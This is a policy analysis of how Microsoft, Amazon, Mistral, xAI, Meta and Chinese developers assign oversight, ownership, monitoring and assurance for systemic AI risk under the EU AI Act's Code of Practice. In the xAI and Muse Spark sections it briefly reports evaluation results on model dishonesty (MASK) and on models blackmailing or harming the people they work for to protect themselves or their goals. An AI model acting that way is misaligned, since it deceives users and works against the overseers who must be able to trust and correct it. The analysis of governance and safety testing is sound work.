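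Microsoft has a better claim to board oversight. It reported in 2024 that its board's Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee oversees its responsible AI policies. A board committee is the right body for this, but "responsible AI" also covers subjects such as fairness and privacy, which could take the committee's attention away from systemic risk. Microsoft's framework refers only to "board oversight". The framework does subject the company's frontier work to independent internal audit, a commitment that Google does not make in version 3.1. This gives the auditors a reason to examine model risk but doesn't show that they have done so.

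Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model exceeds one of the framework's thresholds, the team that tested it reports this to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and a company lawyer. Amazon's senior leaders review and approve the safeguards, then consider how well those safeguards performed in tests before deciding whether to release the model.

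Amazon's obvious risk owner is the senior vice president, who runs the development work that creates the risk. The chief security officer could be the monitor, but would have to do more than receive reports, and security officers don't usually assess whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. As at Google, much depends on the first tests. If the testers wrongly conclude that a model is below the thresholds, then under the framework they have nothing to report to the senior leaders.

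| Responsibility | Microsoft's public arrangement | Amazon's public arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee covers responsible AI in general; it could meet the condition if its work includes systemic risk | The framework stops at senior leadership, so it doesn't show that the condition is met |
| Ownership | Governance executives decide on release; doubtful unless they also run research or products | The head of model development fits well, though Amazon doesn't use the term |
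| Support and monitoring | The governance executives or the responsible AI staff are candidates, but Microsoft doesn't separate this job from the release decision | The chief security officer is a possible holder, but without a clear assignment |
| Assurance | Internal audit may examine the framework; no public evidence of what it has found | The framework assigns no auditor |

Neither company's 2025 framework assigns responsibility for systemic risk to the board's audit committee or to a risk committee. Neither framework covers harmful manipulation as a separate danger, so both companies need to make someone responsible for it under the EU Code.

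Microsoft also sells access to models from other developers, including OpenAI. The provider of such a model normally remains responsible for it under the AI Act, so the Framework mainly has to cover the models Microsoft develops itself. The same applies to Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models on its cloud service. A large customer may still have good reasons to check a risky model, but Commitment 8 does not make the customer's executives responsible for the developer's decisions.

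### Mistral

Mistral AI, a French company founded in 2023, signed the whole Code. It probably has a model above the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk. Epoch AI, an outside research group, has estimated that Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twice the threshold. That model was on the market before August 2025, so Mistral has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

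The status of its successor, Mistral Large 3, is less certain. Mistral released it in December 2025 and reported training it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the usual number format. If Mistral achieved 40% of that speed, a realistic figure for a large training run, the chips together performed about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, a run longer than about 97 days would have crossed the threshold. Mistral knows whether the model crossed it, and must notify the Commission if it did.

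Mistral has published little about who would be responsible. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it joined 15 other companies in promising to publish a safety framework. METR's list, which was made after Google's September 2025 update, does not include one from Mistral, so there is nothing public to compare with the four responsibilities. The AI Office should have a full Framework from Mistral if any of its newer models carries systemic risk.

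The easier conditions for smaller companies would help Mistral considerably. Its chief scientist, for example, could run research and also monitor the risk.

Mistral is too large to rely on small mid-cap status for long. To qualify, a company must have fewer than 750 employees and either a yearly turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, far above the balance-sheet limit, so its status depends on its turnover and headcount. Under the EU's usual rule, a growing company loses the status only after exceeding the limits for two years in a row, so Mistral may still qualify for a while even if it already exceeds them.

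Even with this relief, Mistral would need a body that supervises its managers. The chip-equipment maker ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in the same funding round and received a seat on its strategic committee, which ASML described as an advisory role. If the committee can only advise, it probably isn't a supervisory body in the Code's sense, and Mistral would need another body to supervise its managers.

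## How xAI assigns responsibility after signing only the safety chapter

xAI, which develops the Grok models, gives responsibility for risks to "risk owners", but does not publicly identify them or any board, committee or auditor. In December 2025 it made the same risk owners responsible for audits, although the Code treats assurance as a separate job. It dropped the audits in June 2026 without publicly giving them to anyone else. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in the meantime, but there is no public sign that SpaceX's board oversees systemic risk.

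### What the partial signature changes

Commitment 8 is in the safety chapter, so xAI must assign the same four responsibilities as a company that signed the whole Code. It has to show compliance with the transparency and copyright obligations by other means, but those obligations have little to do with who manages systemic risk.

xAI gave its reasons in a post on the social network X at the end of July 2025. It supported AI safety, but thought that other parts of the Act and the Code would seriously harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It did not object to the safety chapter, so it can hardly argue now that the rules on responsibility were unacceptable.

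### Three frameworks in ten months

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the EU duties began. It has one sentence on who is responsible: xAI designates risk owners and makes them responsible for "proactively mitigating identified risks". The Future of Life Institute compared this version with Measure 8.1 and found no oversight body, no body for support and monitoring, and no internal or external audit function. It also noted that xAI had not explained how it decides whether to release a model.

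The second version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is dated 30 December and is meant to comply with California's SB 53. The third, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and appears to be the latest. Its footnotes cite the Code's safety chapter, though xAI does not call this version a summary of its EU Framework.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
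|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owners' jobs | Reduce identified risks | Reduce risks, watch for serious incidents, carry out periodic audits | Reduce risks, watch for serious incidents |
| Who decides on release | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Published limits for release | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and is dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK | The same | No figures |
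| Who checks that xAI follows the framework | Unspecified | Risk owners, through their audits | Unspecified staff, through legal and compliance reviews |

The June version is stricter in one respect. In both 2025 versions, xAI said the benefits of a release might outweigh a risk revealed by a benchmark. Now it promises to proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. It has also added harmful manipulation, so the framework covers all four of the Commission's examples of systemic risk.

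But the June version has no numerical limits, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment" of the evidence. Who makes that judgment, and whether they want the model released, therefore matters much more than it would under a numerical limit, such as requiring the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous questions.

Most of the June text follows the Code closely, covering risk identification, analysis, acceptance, mitigation, security and incidents in the same order and often in the same words. The governance section, where Commitment 8 would belong, has two sentences, in which xAI states that it has governance structures "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws" and reviews whether its risk management follows the framework. Whoever wrote the document evidently knew the Code well, so xAI probably chose not to publish its allocation of responsibility. The confidential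 Framework may contain a fuller one.

### Owning a risk without running the business

Companies commonly assign each of their main risks to a risk owner, one person who is answerable for it, so that nobody can assume a colleague is dealing with it. xAI does not disclose how it divides the risks among its risk owners. It might have one owner for biological and chemical weapons, another for cyberattacks and a third for loss of control.

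The Code requires the owner of a risk to be an executive who runs the business that creates it. If xAI's owner for biological risk is a specialist who designs the filters that block dangerous questions, that person can improve a weak filter but probably can't delay a launch.

Assigning each risk to a separate owner also works badly when risks overlap. xAI pointed out in 2025 that better hacking skills in a model increase the danger of a rogue AI. If the owner for cyber risk is satisfied with a model but the owner for loss of control is not, somebody with authority over the whole model has to decide.

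None of this is a problem if xAI's risk owners are senior executives who run the relevant business. If they are instead the operational managers whom the ownership condition requires below the executives, xAI has filled the lower level of ownership, which OpenAI leaves unclear, and only needs to identify the executives above it. The public frameworks do not show how senior the risk owners are.

### When the owner is also the auditor

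Under the December framework, the risk owners watched for serious incidents and carried out "periodic audits to enforce framework implementation". Watching for incidents fits the Code reasonably well, since responding to them is part of ownership, but the audits don't fit because the risk owners would be checking their own work.

A risk owner who also does the monitoring and auditing is less likely to look for faults in a test, and may not want to find them. For example, xAI measured its limit on biology and chemistry questions with an internal set of questions that it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Suppose a new model answers 4% of the restricted questions, which is within the limit. An independent monitor could try questions that the risk owner had not seen, in case the model did well only on familiar ones. An auditor could check whether staff had removed difficult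 questions before the test.

It was even more important for someone to question the limit on dishonesty. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI's limit allowed it to release a model that was dishonest in 49% of cases. This may have been a practical starting point, and xAI planned to add limits based on other tests. But an executive whose job was to challenge the risk owner should have asked why the limit was so high.

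The legal and compliance reviews in the June version could be an improvement if the reviewers are independent of the risk owners. But like OpenAI's reviews, they do not test whether the framework is adequate. xAI also uses SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside auditors examine a company's controls over a period of time, but it cites them only for information security. xAI has not publicly explained why it dropped the risk owners' audits. If its confidential Framework contained the same rule, the AI Office should find the reason in the changelog.

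xAI has one check that is unusual among AI developers. Grok answers users in public on X, and xAI follows their reactions so that it can respond quickly to problems. The public may well notice flattery or false answers before the company does. But this does little to reveal someone seeking help with a weapon in a private chat, and xAI acknowledged that private use limits what outsiders can report. The public also cannot test a model before its release.

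xAI may have had too few people working on safety to separate the roles. A letter to SpaceX investors, described on the website of the AI policy group Encode, cites a *Washington Post* report that only "two or three" people were working on safety at xAI in January 2026. The figure is second-hand and may be out of date. If it was accurate, xAI could not have staffed separate monitoring and audit teams at the time, regardless of what its Framework promised.

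### Which company is now the provider

Grok's provider under the AI Act is probably now SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company based in Austin, Texas. Neither its terms of service nor the June framework confirms this.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. In May, Musk announced that xAI would stop operating as a separate company, and it took the name SpaceXAI about two months later, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October, he announced that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence". Chu (2026) reported the change the same day in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

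The contracts with users are better evidence than the brand names. In April, consumers contracted with X.AI LLC, also a Nevada company, under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026). Since 27 October, consumers, including those in Europe, have contracted with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). Business customers get access to the models from the same company under SpaceXSI's enterprise *Terms of Service* (2026).

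SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC may be X.AI LLC under a new name. If so, xAI's signature and its Framework still apply. If a different company has taken over the models, the AI Office needs to know whether that company accepts the signature, and the Framework has to describe the new company's management. The Commission's list of signatories still names only "xAI".

Irish law governs disputes with European consumers, but that does not make an Irish company the provider. People use Grok on X under X's own terms, but this probably doesn't change the provider either, because X would normally count as a business that builds on the model.

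The AI Office might also want to hold SpaceX itself responsible. A court notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes a challenge to a similar idea under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The challenged decision treated companies and people linked to X as part of a single provider. The outcome would not settle how to read the AI Act.

### Whether SpaceX changed the oversight

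The purchase probably changed little about who has the final say on Grok, because Musk was already chief executive of both companies. It matters more for oversight. An LLC does not need a board of directors, so SpaceX's board may now be the natural overseer.

In a June 2026 share prospectus, SpaceX stated that after the sale Musk would be chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the board, and would control the election of directors. Stock exchange rules would also allow the company to operate without a majority of independent directors. A committee of non-executive directors could still satisfy the Code's oversight condition, which does not require them to be independent of the main shareholder, even though Musk would control their election and be the executive they oversaw. At Anthropic, by contrast, an independent trust has appointed most of the directors.

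There is no public evidence that SpaceX has created such a committee for systemic risk or given the task to an existing one. The June framework does not mention SpaceX's board, although it took effect almost five months after the purchase. In the prospectus, SpaceX said that many of the steps to set up the management team, structure and controls for its AI business were "not yet complete". Responsibilities may therefore have changed since.

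SpaceX did at least list the AI Act among the regulatory risks to xAI's business, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). But a board can closely monitor the risk of a fine without asking whether Grok could help someone make a pathogen.

SpaceX's auditors may not have much time for AI models either. In June, the company had not yet tested its financial controls to the standard that US law will eventually require of it as a listed company. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have had years to do this.

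### The June framework and the four responsibilities

| Responsibility | What the June 2026 framework provides | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | No board, committee or independent body | No |
| Ownership | Risk owners whose seniority and other duties are unknown | Not shown, because no executive has the role |
| Support and monitoring | Risk owners watch for incidents, but no separate executive checks their work | No |
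| Assurance | Legal and compliance reviews by unspecified people, with no report to an overseer | No |

Based on the public text, xAI does not qualify for the presumption. Google's framework doesn't identify anyone either, but it provides for a governance function to approve certain releases and governance bodies to review a yearly assessment. xAI mentions no comparable body.

xAI can't rely on the easier conditions for smaller companies, even if its safety team is tiny, because SpaceX's staff and turnover normally count too. If the confidential Framework contains only risk owners and compliance reviews, xAI has probably failed the basic duty as well, since nobody oversees systemic risk.

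xAI could keep its risk owners and still meet the four conditions, by placing them under the executives in charge of developing and selling Grok and giving the other three responsibilities to suitable people outside that business.

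## Meta and other developers that have not signed

A developer that has not signed the Code's safety chapter is not bound by Commitment 8, but Article 55 still requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and it has to convince the Commission that its methods are adequate. Meta is the best-known developer in this position. Since April 2026, its public framework has named two posts that decide whether to release a model, which is more than Google's or xAI's framework does. But the person in one post supervises the person in the other and also runs the development of Meta's models, so it is unclear who independently checks their decisions.

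### What a non-signatory has to show

A provider that follows neither a code of practice nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. Article 53(4) sets this rule for all general-purpose models, and Article 55(2) repeats it for models with systemic risk. The Commission adds in its online Q&A on the Act that the provider must explain why its means are adequate.

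A non-signatory must show that it manages systemic risk well enough to meet its duties under the Act. It does not have to copy the Code's four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), because Article 55 does not list them. The Commission could not find it in breach merely because it has no chief risk officer.

The European Commission's answers support this reading. The Commission says the Act "does not require any particular internal governance within the company" and contrasts this with the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of those systems need a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. So the lawmakers knew how to require a company to allocate responsibility, but did not require it of developers of general-purpose models.

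The roles still matter as evidence, because a company that can't explain who decides whether a risk is acceptable will struggle to show that it keeps risks acceptable. But a non-signatory can have good evidence under Article 55 without a risk committee or an auditor. For example, it might have a safety team that can block any release and whose head only the board can dismiss, along with records showing that the team held back two models until engineers had fixed real problems. That is better evidence than having all four roles filled on paper and no record of anyone ever objecting.

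### What the Commission's guidelines suggest

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that a non-signatory carry out a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the Code. The company would note, for instance, that the Code expects support and monitoring to be handled by an executive who runs neither research nor products. It would then describe its own arrangement, explain why it works equally well, and attach evidence such as minutes or test records. The guidelines offer this as an example, so a company may make its case another way.

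Under the guidelines, signatories will receive more trust from the Commission, while non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The reason given in the guidelines is that the AI Office will know less about how non-signatories comply.

A signatory must send the AI Office its Framework, including the passage on who is responsible for what. A non-signatory has not promised to do this, and the technical documentation that the Act requires covers the model and its testing but not the company's committees, so the AI Office may have to ask for the information. A non-signatory could avoid some of these questions by volunteering it, and the European Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively whether or not they use the Code.

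### Whether the Code is the benchmark in practice

There are good reasons to expect the AI Office to measure every developer against the Code. The Commission has found the Code adequate, and there is no harmonised standard. The Code also gives officials specific answers to questions that the word "adequate" does little to settle, such as whether a head of research may review their own team's tests. Signatories could also fairly complain if a competitor were allowed to do less.

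The first formal requests for information, in August 2026, suggest the same. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, takes them to mean that the AI Office expects a company to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, a non-signatory can choose its methods but has to address the same matters as a signatory. His firm has a commercial interest in companies taking the requests seriously, but it has also dealt directly with the AI Office.

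The main argument against requiring non-signatories to match the Code measure by measure is that the Code would no longer be voluntary and the alternative in Article 55(2) would be pointless. Even a signatory may depart from the four conditions if its allocation of responsibility suits its structure, so it would be odd to apply them more strictly to a company that refused to sign.

This last argument seems decisive about roles. The Code will probably shape the AI Office's questions, including who checks the people who want to release the model. A non-signatory needs a convincing answer, though it can differ from the Code's. But an unusual arrangement takes more work to defend, and the company can't be sure in advance that its defence will succeed.

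### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also warned that the Code would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

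Kaplan did not single out Commitment 8, but his objection that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit there, because Article 55 does not assign roles. The objection is a weaker reason for not signing, since a company that does not sign must still persuade the Commission that someone competent is managing the risk.

Meta does not seem to have changed its mind. Christoph still described it as the most prominent non-signatory in May 2026, and the Commission's current list of signatories does not include it.

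### Which Meta models are on the EU market

Meta has at least one current model on the EU market. On 7 December 2026, Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the European launch of Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users. According to *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026), a report on the small Hungarian technology site iTouch.hu, the agent runs on a model called Muse Spark. Muse had appeared in app stores in several countries, including Germany and Romania, but Meta had not confirmed which countries it fully supported.

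Keeping the model on its own servers does not exempt Meta from the Act, because the European Commission considers a model to be on the market if the developer uses it internally and it is essential for a product offered to others in the EU.

Muse Spark probably reached Europeans earlier through Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta announced the chatbot's European launch in *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025), and Muse Spark began powering it in 2026. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no case in the first five months of 2026 of a developer releasing a model publicly but delaying its EU release or withholding it from the EU. This is only indirect evidence, because Meta could run different models in different regions.

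| Model | Availability in the EU | When the Act's duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Meta released the text-only models there | By 2 August 2027 |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Meta's licence withheld the models from EU companies | By 2 August 2027 for any version already on the EU market before August 2025 |
| Muse Spark (April 2026 onwards) | In the Muse agent, and probably in Meta AI | Already |
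| Muse Wonder (October 2026) | Not confirmed | From its EU release |

The gaps in the Llama rows came from a dispute over privacy law. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reports that Meta held back models that handle both images and text because it feared breaching the EU's data protection rules. The Decoder's *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now* reports that Meta planned to do the same with Llama 4. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, almost four times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so Meta will have to account for it in 2027 if it still offers the model.

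Meta has not published the equivalent figure for Muse Spark, but the model very probably carries systemic risk too. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), version 1.1 scored 52.0% on one virology test, compared with 52.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta also concluded that without safeguards the model could substantially contribute to a chemical or biological catastrophe.

Muse Wonder is more capable still. Developers can use it through Meta's programming interface and its coding tool, and it is due to power the paid version of the Muse agent. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's obligations under the Act depend on whether it publishes the model's weights. That is true of some documentation duties for ordinary models, but the European Commission is clear that the open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic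 risk. Publishing the weights does add to the responsibility of whoever approves the release, because Meta can't recall weights that other people have copied and no overseer can reverse the decision.

### From "a leadership team" to two named posts

When Meta refused to sign, its policy on severe risks was the Frontier AI Framework. Under version 1.1 (Meta, 2025), research and product teams reviewed the risk that remained after safeguards, with help from a mixed group of specialists if needed. "A leadership team" then either approved the release, asked for more tests or required more safeguards. Unspecified "senior-level decision-makers" approved the final judgement on how much a model would help an attacker. When the Future of Life Institute compared this version with Measure 8.1, it could not tell who was on the leadership team, and it found no internal or external audit function.

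Meta replaced the policy on 7 April 2026 with version 2, which has a new name. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* divides the work as follows:

- The chief AI officer oversees the whole process of testing models and adding safeguards.
- The Director of Alignment and Risk, whom the chief AI officer supervises, carries out the risk assessments, sees to the safeguards and produces the reports on each model.
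- An "internal governance function" periodically reviews how Meta manages risk and oversees product teams' compliance.
- The board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance.

Meta calls this a "Lines of Defense" model, so it starts from the same idea as the Code. Although Meta objects to signing the Code, other parts of version 2 are so close to it that Meta's staff probably consulted it while writing them. For example, Meta promises a regular "Framework assessment" with the same name, deadline and grounds for an earlier review as the one in the Code's Measure 1.3.

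The new framework is inconsistent about who approves a release. Its description of the decision lets either the chief AI officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a model, but its section on accountability requires the chief AI officer's approval for deployment. Under the first passage, the director could release a model without review by the chief AI officer, who is in charge of developing it. The second would let the chief AI officer block any release.

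Version 2 also leaves more decisions to these two people. It changes the labels on Meta's top two risk levels from "stop development" and "do not release" to "develop with mitigations" and "deploy with mitigations". The change at the lower level is smaller than it looks, because Meta could already release such a model once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. At the higher level, Meta used to pause development while it investigated, but it can now continue if it judges the risks acceptable.

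On the other hand, Meta made the levels easier to reach. A model used to reach the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that nobody could carry it out without the model. Now a model generally reaches that level if it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. More models will reach these levels, so the chief AI officer and the director will have to judge more often whether the safeguards are good enough.

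### Meta's roles and the Code's conditions

Meta has not signed, so the presumption of fulfilment does not apply to it. Comparing Meta with the four conditions is still useful because it resembles the gap analysis that the guidelines suggest. The table uses only what Meta has published.

| Code condition | Meta's published equivalent | Gap | Evidence that could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight by a specific board committee or independent body | The board oversees product and regulatory compliance | No committee has the task, and Meta does not mention systemic risk | A committee charter that covers systemic risk, and minutes showing that directors questioned a release |
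| Ownership by executives who run research or products, with managers under them | The chief AI officer, who is in charge of model development | Little at the top; no role for product executives or for the managers of training runs | Written delegations to those managers, and a named person in charge of serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring by an executive with no research or product role | The Director of Alignment and Risk | The director reports to the risk owner, may approve releases and may not be an executive | A separate executive with this task, or proof that the director can take a disagreement to the board |
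| Assurance, with results going to the overseers | The internal governance function's periodic reviews | Meta does not identify who runs the function or who receives its findings | A review of a Muse release that went to the directors, and a record of what they did about it |

Meta's strongest area is risk ownership. It developed its latest models under Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Wang can stop a training run or hold back a model, which is the authority the Code calls for in a risk owner. But the Muse agent can browse the web and manage a user's email and calendar, so some of the risk comes from how Meta builds and sells the product. The framework does not make any product executive responsible for that risk.

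The monitoring role is the weakest, because the director depends on Wang for staff, money and computing power, and needs his agreement to change the framework. A director who thinks a test was too easy has to persuade Wang, whose model passed it. Meta could fairly defend having such a director as efficient, because someone who works close to the people who build the models learns of problems early. But that does not explain why nobody more independent checks the same work.

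Meta could probably meet the Code's oversight requirement without creating a new committee. Its board already has an audit and risk oversight committee, which could take on systemic risk if it does not already cover it. However, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman, and he controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who wanted to delay an important model against his wishes.

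Meta's internal governance function comes closer to assurance than OpenAI's or xAI's compliance reviews, because it also examines how Meta manages risk. Meta says the function has enough access and resources to do this well. If the function is independent of Wang and reports to the board, Meta has a good case that it meets the assurance condition. But the framework describes the function's compliance work as covering "product teams", so the function may have little involvement with the laboratory that trains the models.

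These roles also cover only some of the risks that concern the EU. Meta's framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It treats nuclear and radiological threats as subjects for further research, and it has no category for harmful manipulation, although one of its cyber scenarios involves large-scale fraud. Meta handles other risks through its wider governance. In a gap analysis, it would need to explain who decides whether those risks are acceptable.

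The framework also does not automatically cover every model that the Act covers. It applies to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's threshold, or with especially dangerous capabilities. A model between the two thresholds could therefore be subject to Article 55 without the chief AI officer or the director having any duties towards it under the framework. Meta has now rated Muse Spark as potentially dangerous, and the capability test includes models at least as advanced as one with that rating, so it should cover most models between the thresholds.

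Meta has published a clearer allocation of responsibility than some signatories. It also rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while two signatories, xAI and Mistral, received failing grades. The index covers all of a company's safety work, so it is of little use for comparing how companies assign responsibility. Its results do suggest that whether a company has signed the code is a poor guide to how much it does on safety.

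### The decisions to release Muse Spark

Meta promised in its new framework that the report on each model would detail the "internal governance processes that recommended the model for deployment". It also promised, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), to explain the reasons for its decisions. Its first such report, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, presented the evidence behind the launch and concluded that the remaining risks were acceptable.

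The July 2026 report on version 1.1 is over 100 pages long, but its governance section is a single paragraph. In it, Meta states that it followed the framework and gave the model to a small group of outside users before launch. The paragraph does not mention the chief AI officer, the director, the internal governance function or the board. The teams listed as the report's authors specialise in preparedness, alignment and security, and the first team listed belongs to the laboratory that built the model.

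Meta had to make difficult judgements for this release. In cybersecurity, version 1.1 solved 92.9% of the challenges in the Cybench test, up from 65.4% for version 1.0. On ExploitGym, a much harder test, it scored only 0.8%, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5. Meta cautiously treated the model as possibly high-risk without safeguards, then decided that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". An independent monitor would be most useful at this second step, because that decision allowed the launch.

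Another result shows why it matters who sets the limits. Agentic Misalignment tests whether a model will harm the people it works for, for example through blackmail, to protect itself or its goals. Meta gave a score of at most 50% as an example of what it would accept from a model with certain capabilities. It published that figure in April 2026, the month it launched Muse Spark 1.0, and later reported that this version had scored 47.7%.

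Meta may have had good reasons for the figure, and it described such limits as provisional. Version 1.1 scored only 1.1%, so the problem did not last. But if the people who set the limit also wanted the model to pass, someone else should have asked whether they knew the score when they set it. Under the Code, the monitoring executive would ask this, and the AI Office could reasonably ask who does so at Meta.

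### Chinese developers and their EU representatives

No major Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list of signatories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Any of them that provides a model with systemic risk in the EU has to demonstrate compliance by means other than the code, as Meta does.

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published much less to support their case. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from any of them, so there is none to compare with the Code's four roles. At the 2024 Seoul summit Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised to publish one. It reported having 20 to 30 technical staff working on safety, and a written policy of alerting a regulator if a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. That policy is relevant to incidents, but it does not show who decides that a model has crossed the threshold.

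Some Chinese models may fall outside Article 55. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each of the 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The European Commission does not expect the provider of such a model to meet the safety duties unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. Newer and larger models could easily exceed the threshold.

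Crossing the threshold matters especially for developers that publish their models' weights, as the leading Chinese companies often do. A provider outside the EU with a genuinely open model needs an authorised representative in the EU only if the model is above the threshold, in which case it must appoint one before putting the model on the market. This also applies to Meta if its American parent company is the provider.

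Under Article 54, the authorised representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its obligations, including those on systemic risk. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. This gives the AI Office a contact in the EU when the developer's managers are in Beijing or Hangzhou.

A representative is a poor substitute for a risk owner or an overseer, because it can't stop a training run and may know only what the developer tells it. Its one real power comes from its duty to end its mandate, and immediately tell the AI Office why, if it has reason to believe that the provider is breaching the Act. A representative that takes this duty seriously will want to know who manages systemic risk at the company before it accepts the job.

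## Resources, risk culture and independent reviews

The Code also covers resources (Measure 8.2) and risk culture (Measure 8.3), because someone responsible for systemic risk can achieve little without staff, or if colleagues are afraid to report problems. Developers publish almost nothing about their spending on systemic risk management. They publish more about whistleblowing, but of nine companies the Future of Life Institute compared in 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI have put a full policy online.

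### People, money, information and computing power

Under Measure 8.2, management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people who hold the four responsibilities. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code lists staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. A signatory must provide all four kinds of resources, because the glossary treats such a list as a minimum. The amounts only have to be "appropriate for the systemic risks", so the Code sets no minimum headcount or budget.

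Computing power is on the list because testing a model can take a lot of it. To find out whether a model can break into well-defended software, testers may have to run it many times with different tools and instructions. The researchers training the next model need the same chips, and if the head of research decides who gets them, the tests may have to wait until just before the launch.

The measure does not specify whether the executives or the supervisory body must oversee resource allocation. If an executive who runs research oversaw it, they would be reviewing their own choices, so a cautious company would also show its board what the risk staff asked for and what they received.

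Giving a team direct access to training and testing records would work better than giving it a right to request test results, which is of little use if the team doesn't know the tests took place.

### What developers disclose about resources

Meta, which has not signed the Code, has published wording similar to Measure 8.2. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's chief AI officer must give the Director of Alignment and Risk enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" work. Unlike Measure 8.2, Meta's wording does not mention access to information.

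Companies promise resources for safety much more often than they publish figures for them. The institute's 2026 comparison with Commitment 8 names safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but gives a headcount only for Z.ai. Z.ai reported at least ten technical staff in its safety centre, down from 20 to 30 in its 2025 report. The earlier figure covered three teams, so the drop may only reflect a different way of counting. The comparison doesn't give any company's safety budget or the share of its computing power used for safety.

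In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The case predates the Code, but it shows why a board should check whether a team receives the resources it was promised.

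Large donations can also give a misleading impression of a developer's resources for managing systemic risk. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. The money may pay for useful safety research and independent testing, but it does not show what resources the people responsible for systemic risk inside OpenAI have.

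### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and to ensure that the people managing systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The Code gives seven examples of what a healthy culture looks like:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the Framework to staff.
2. Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
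3. The people who assess risk are independent enough to be unbiased, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the Framework.
5. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for instance on its website.
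7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true.

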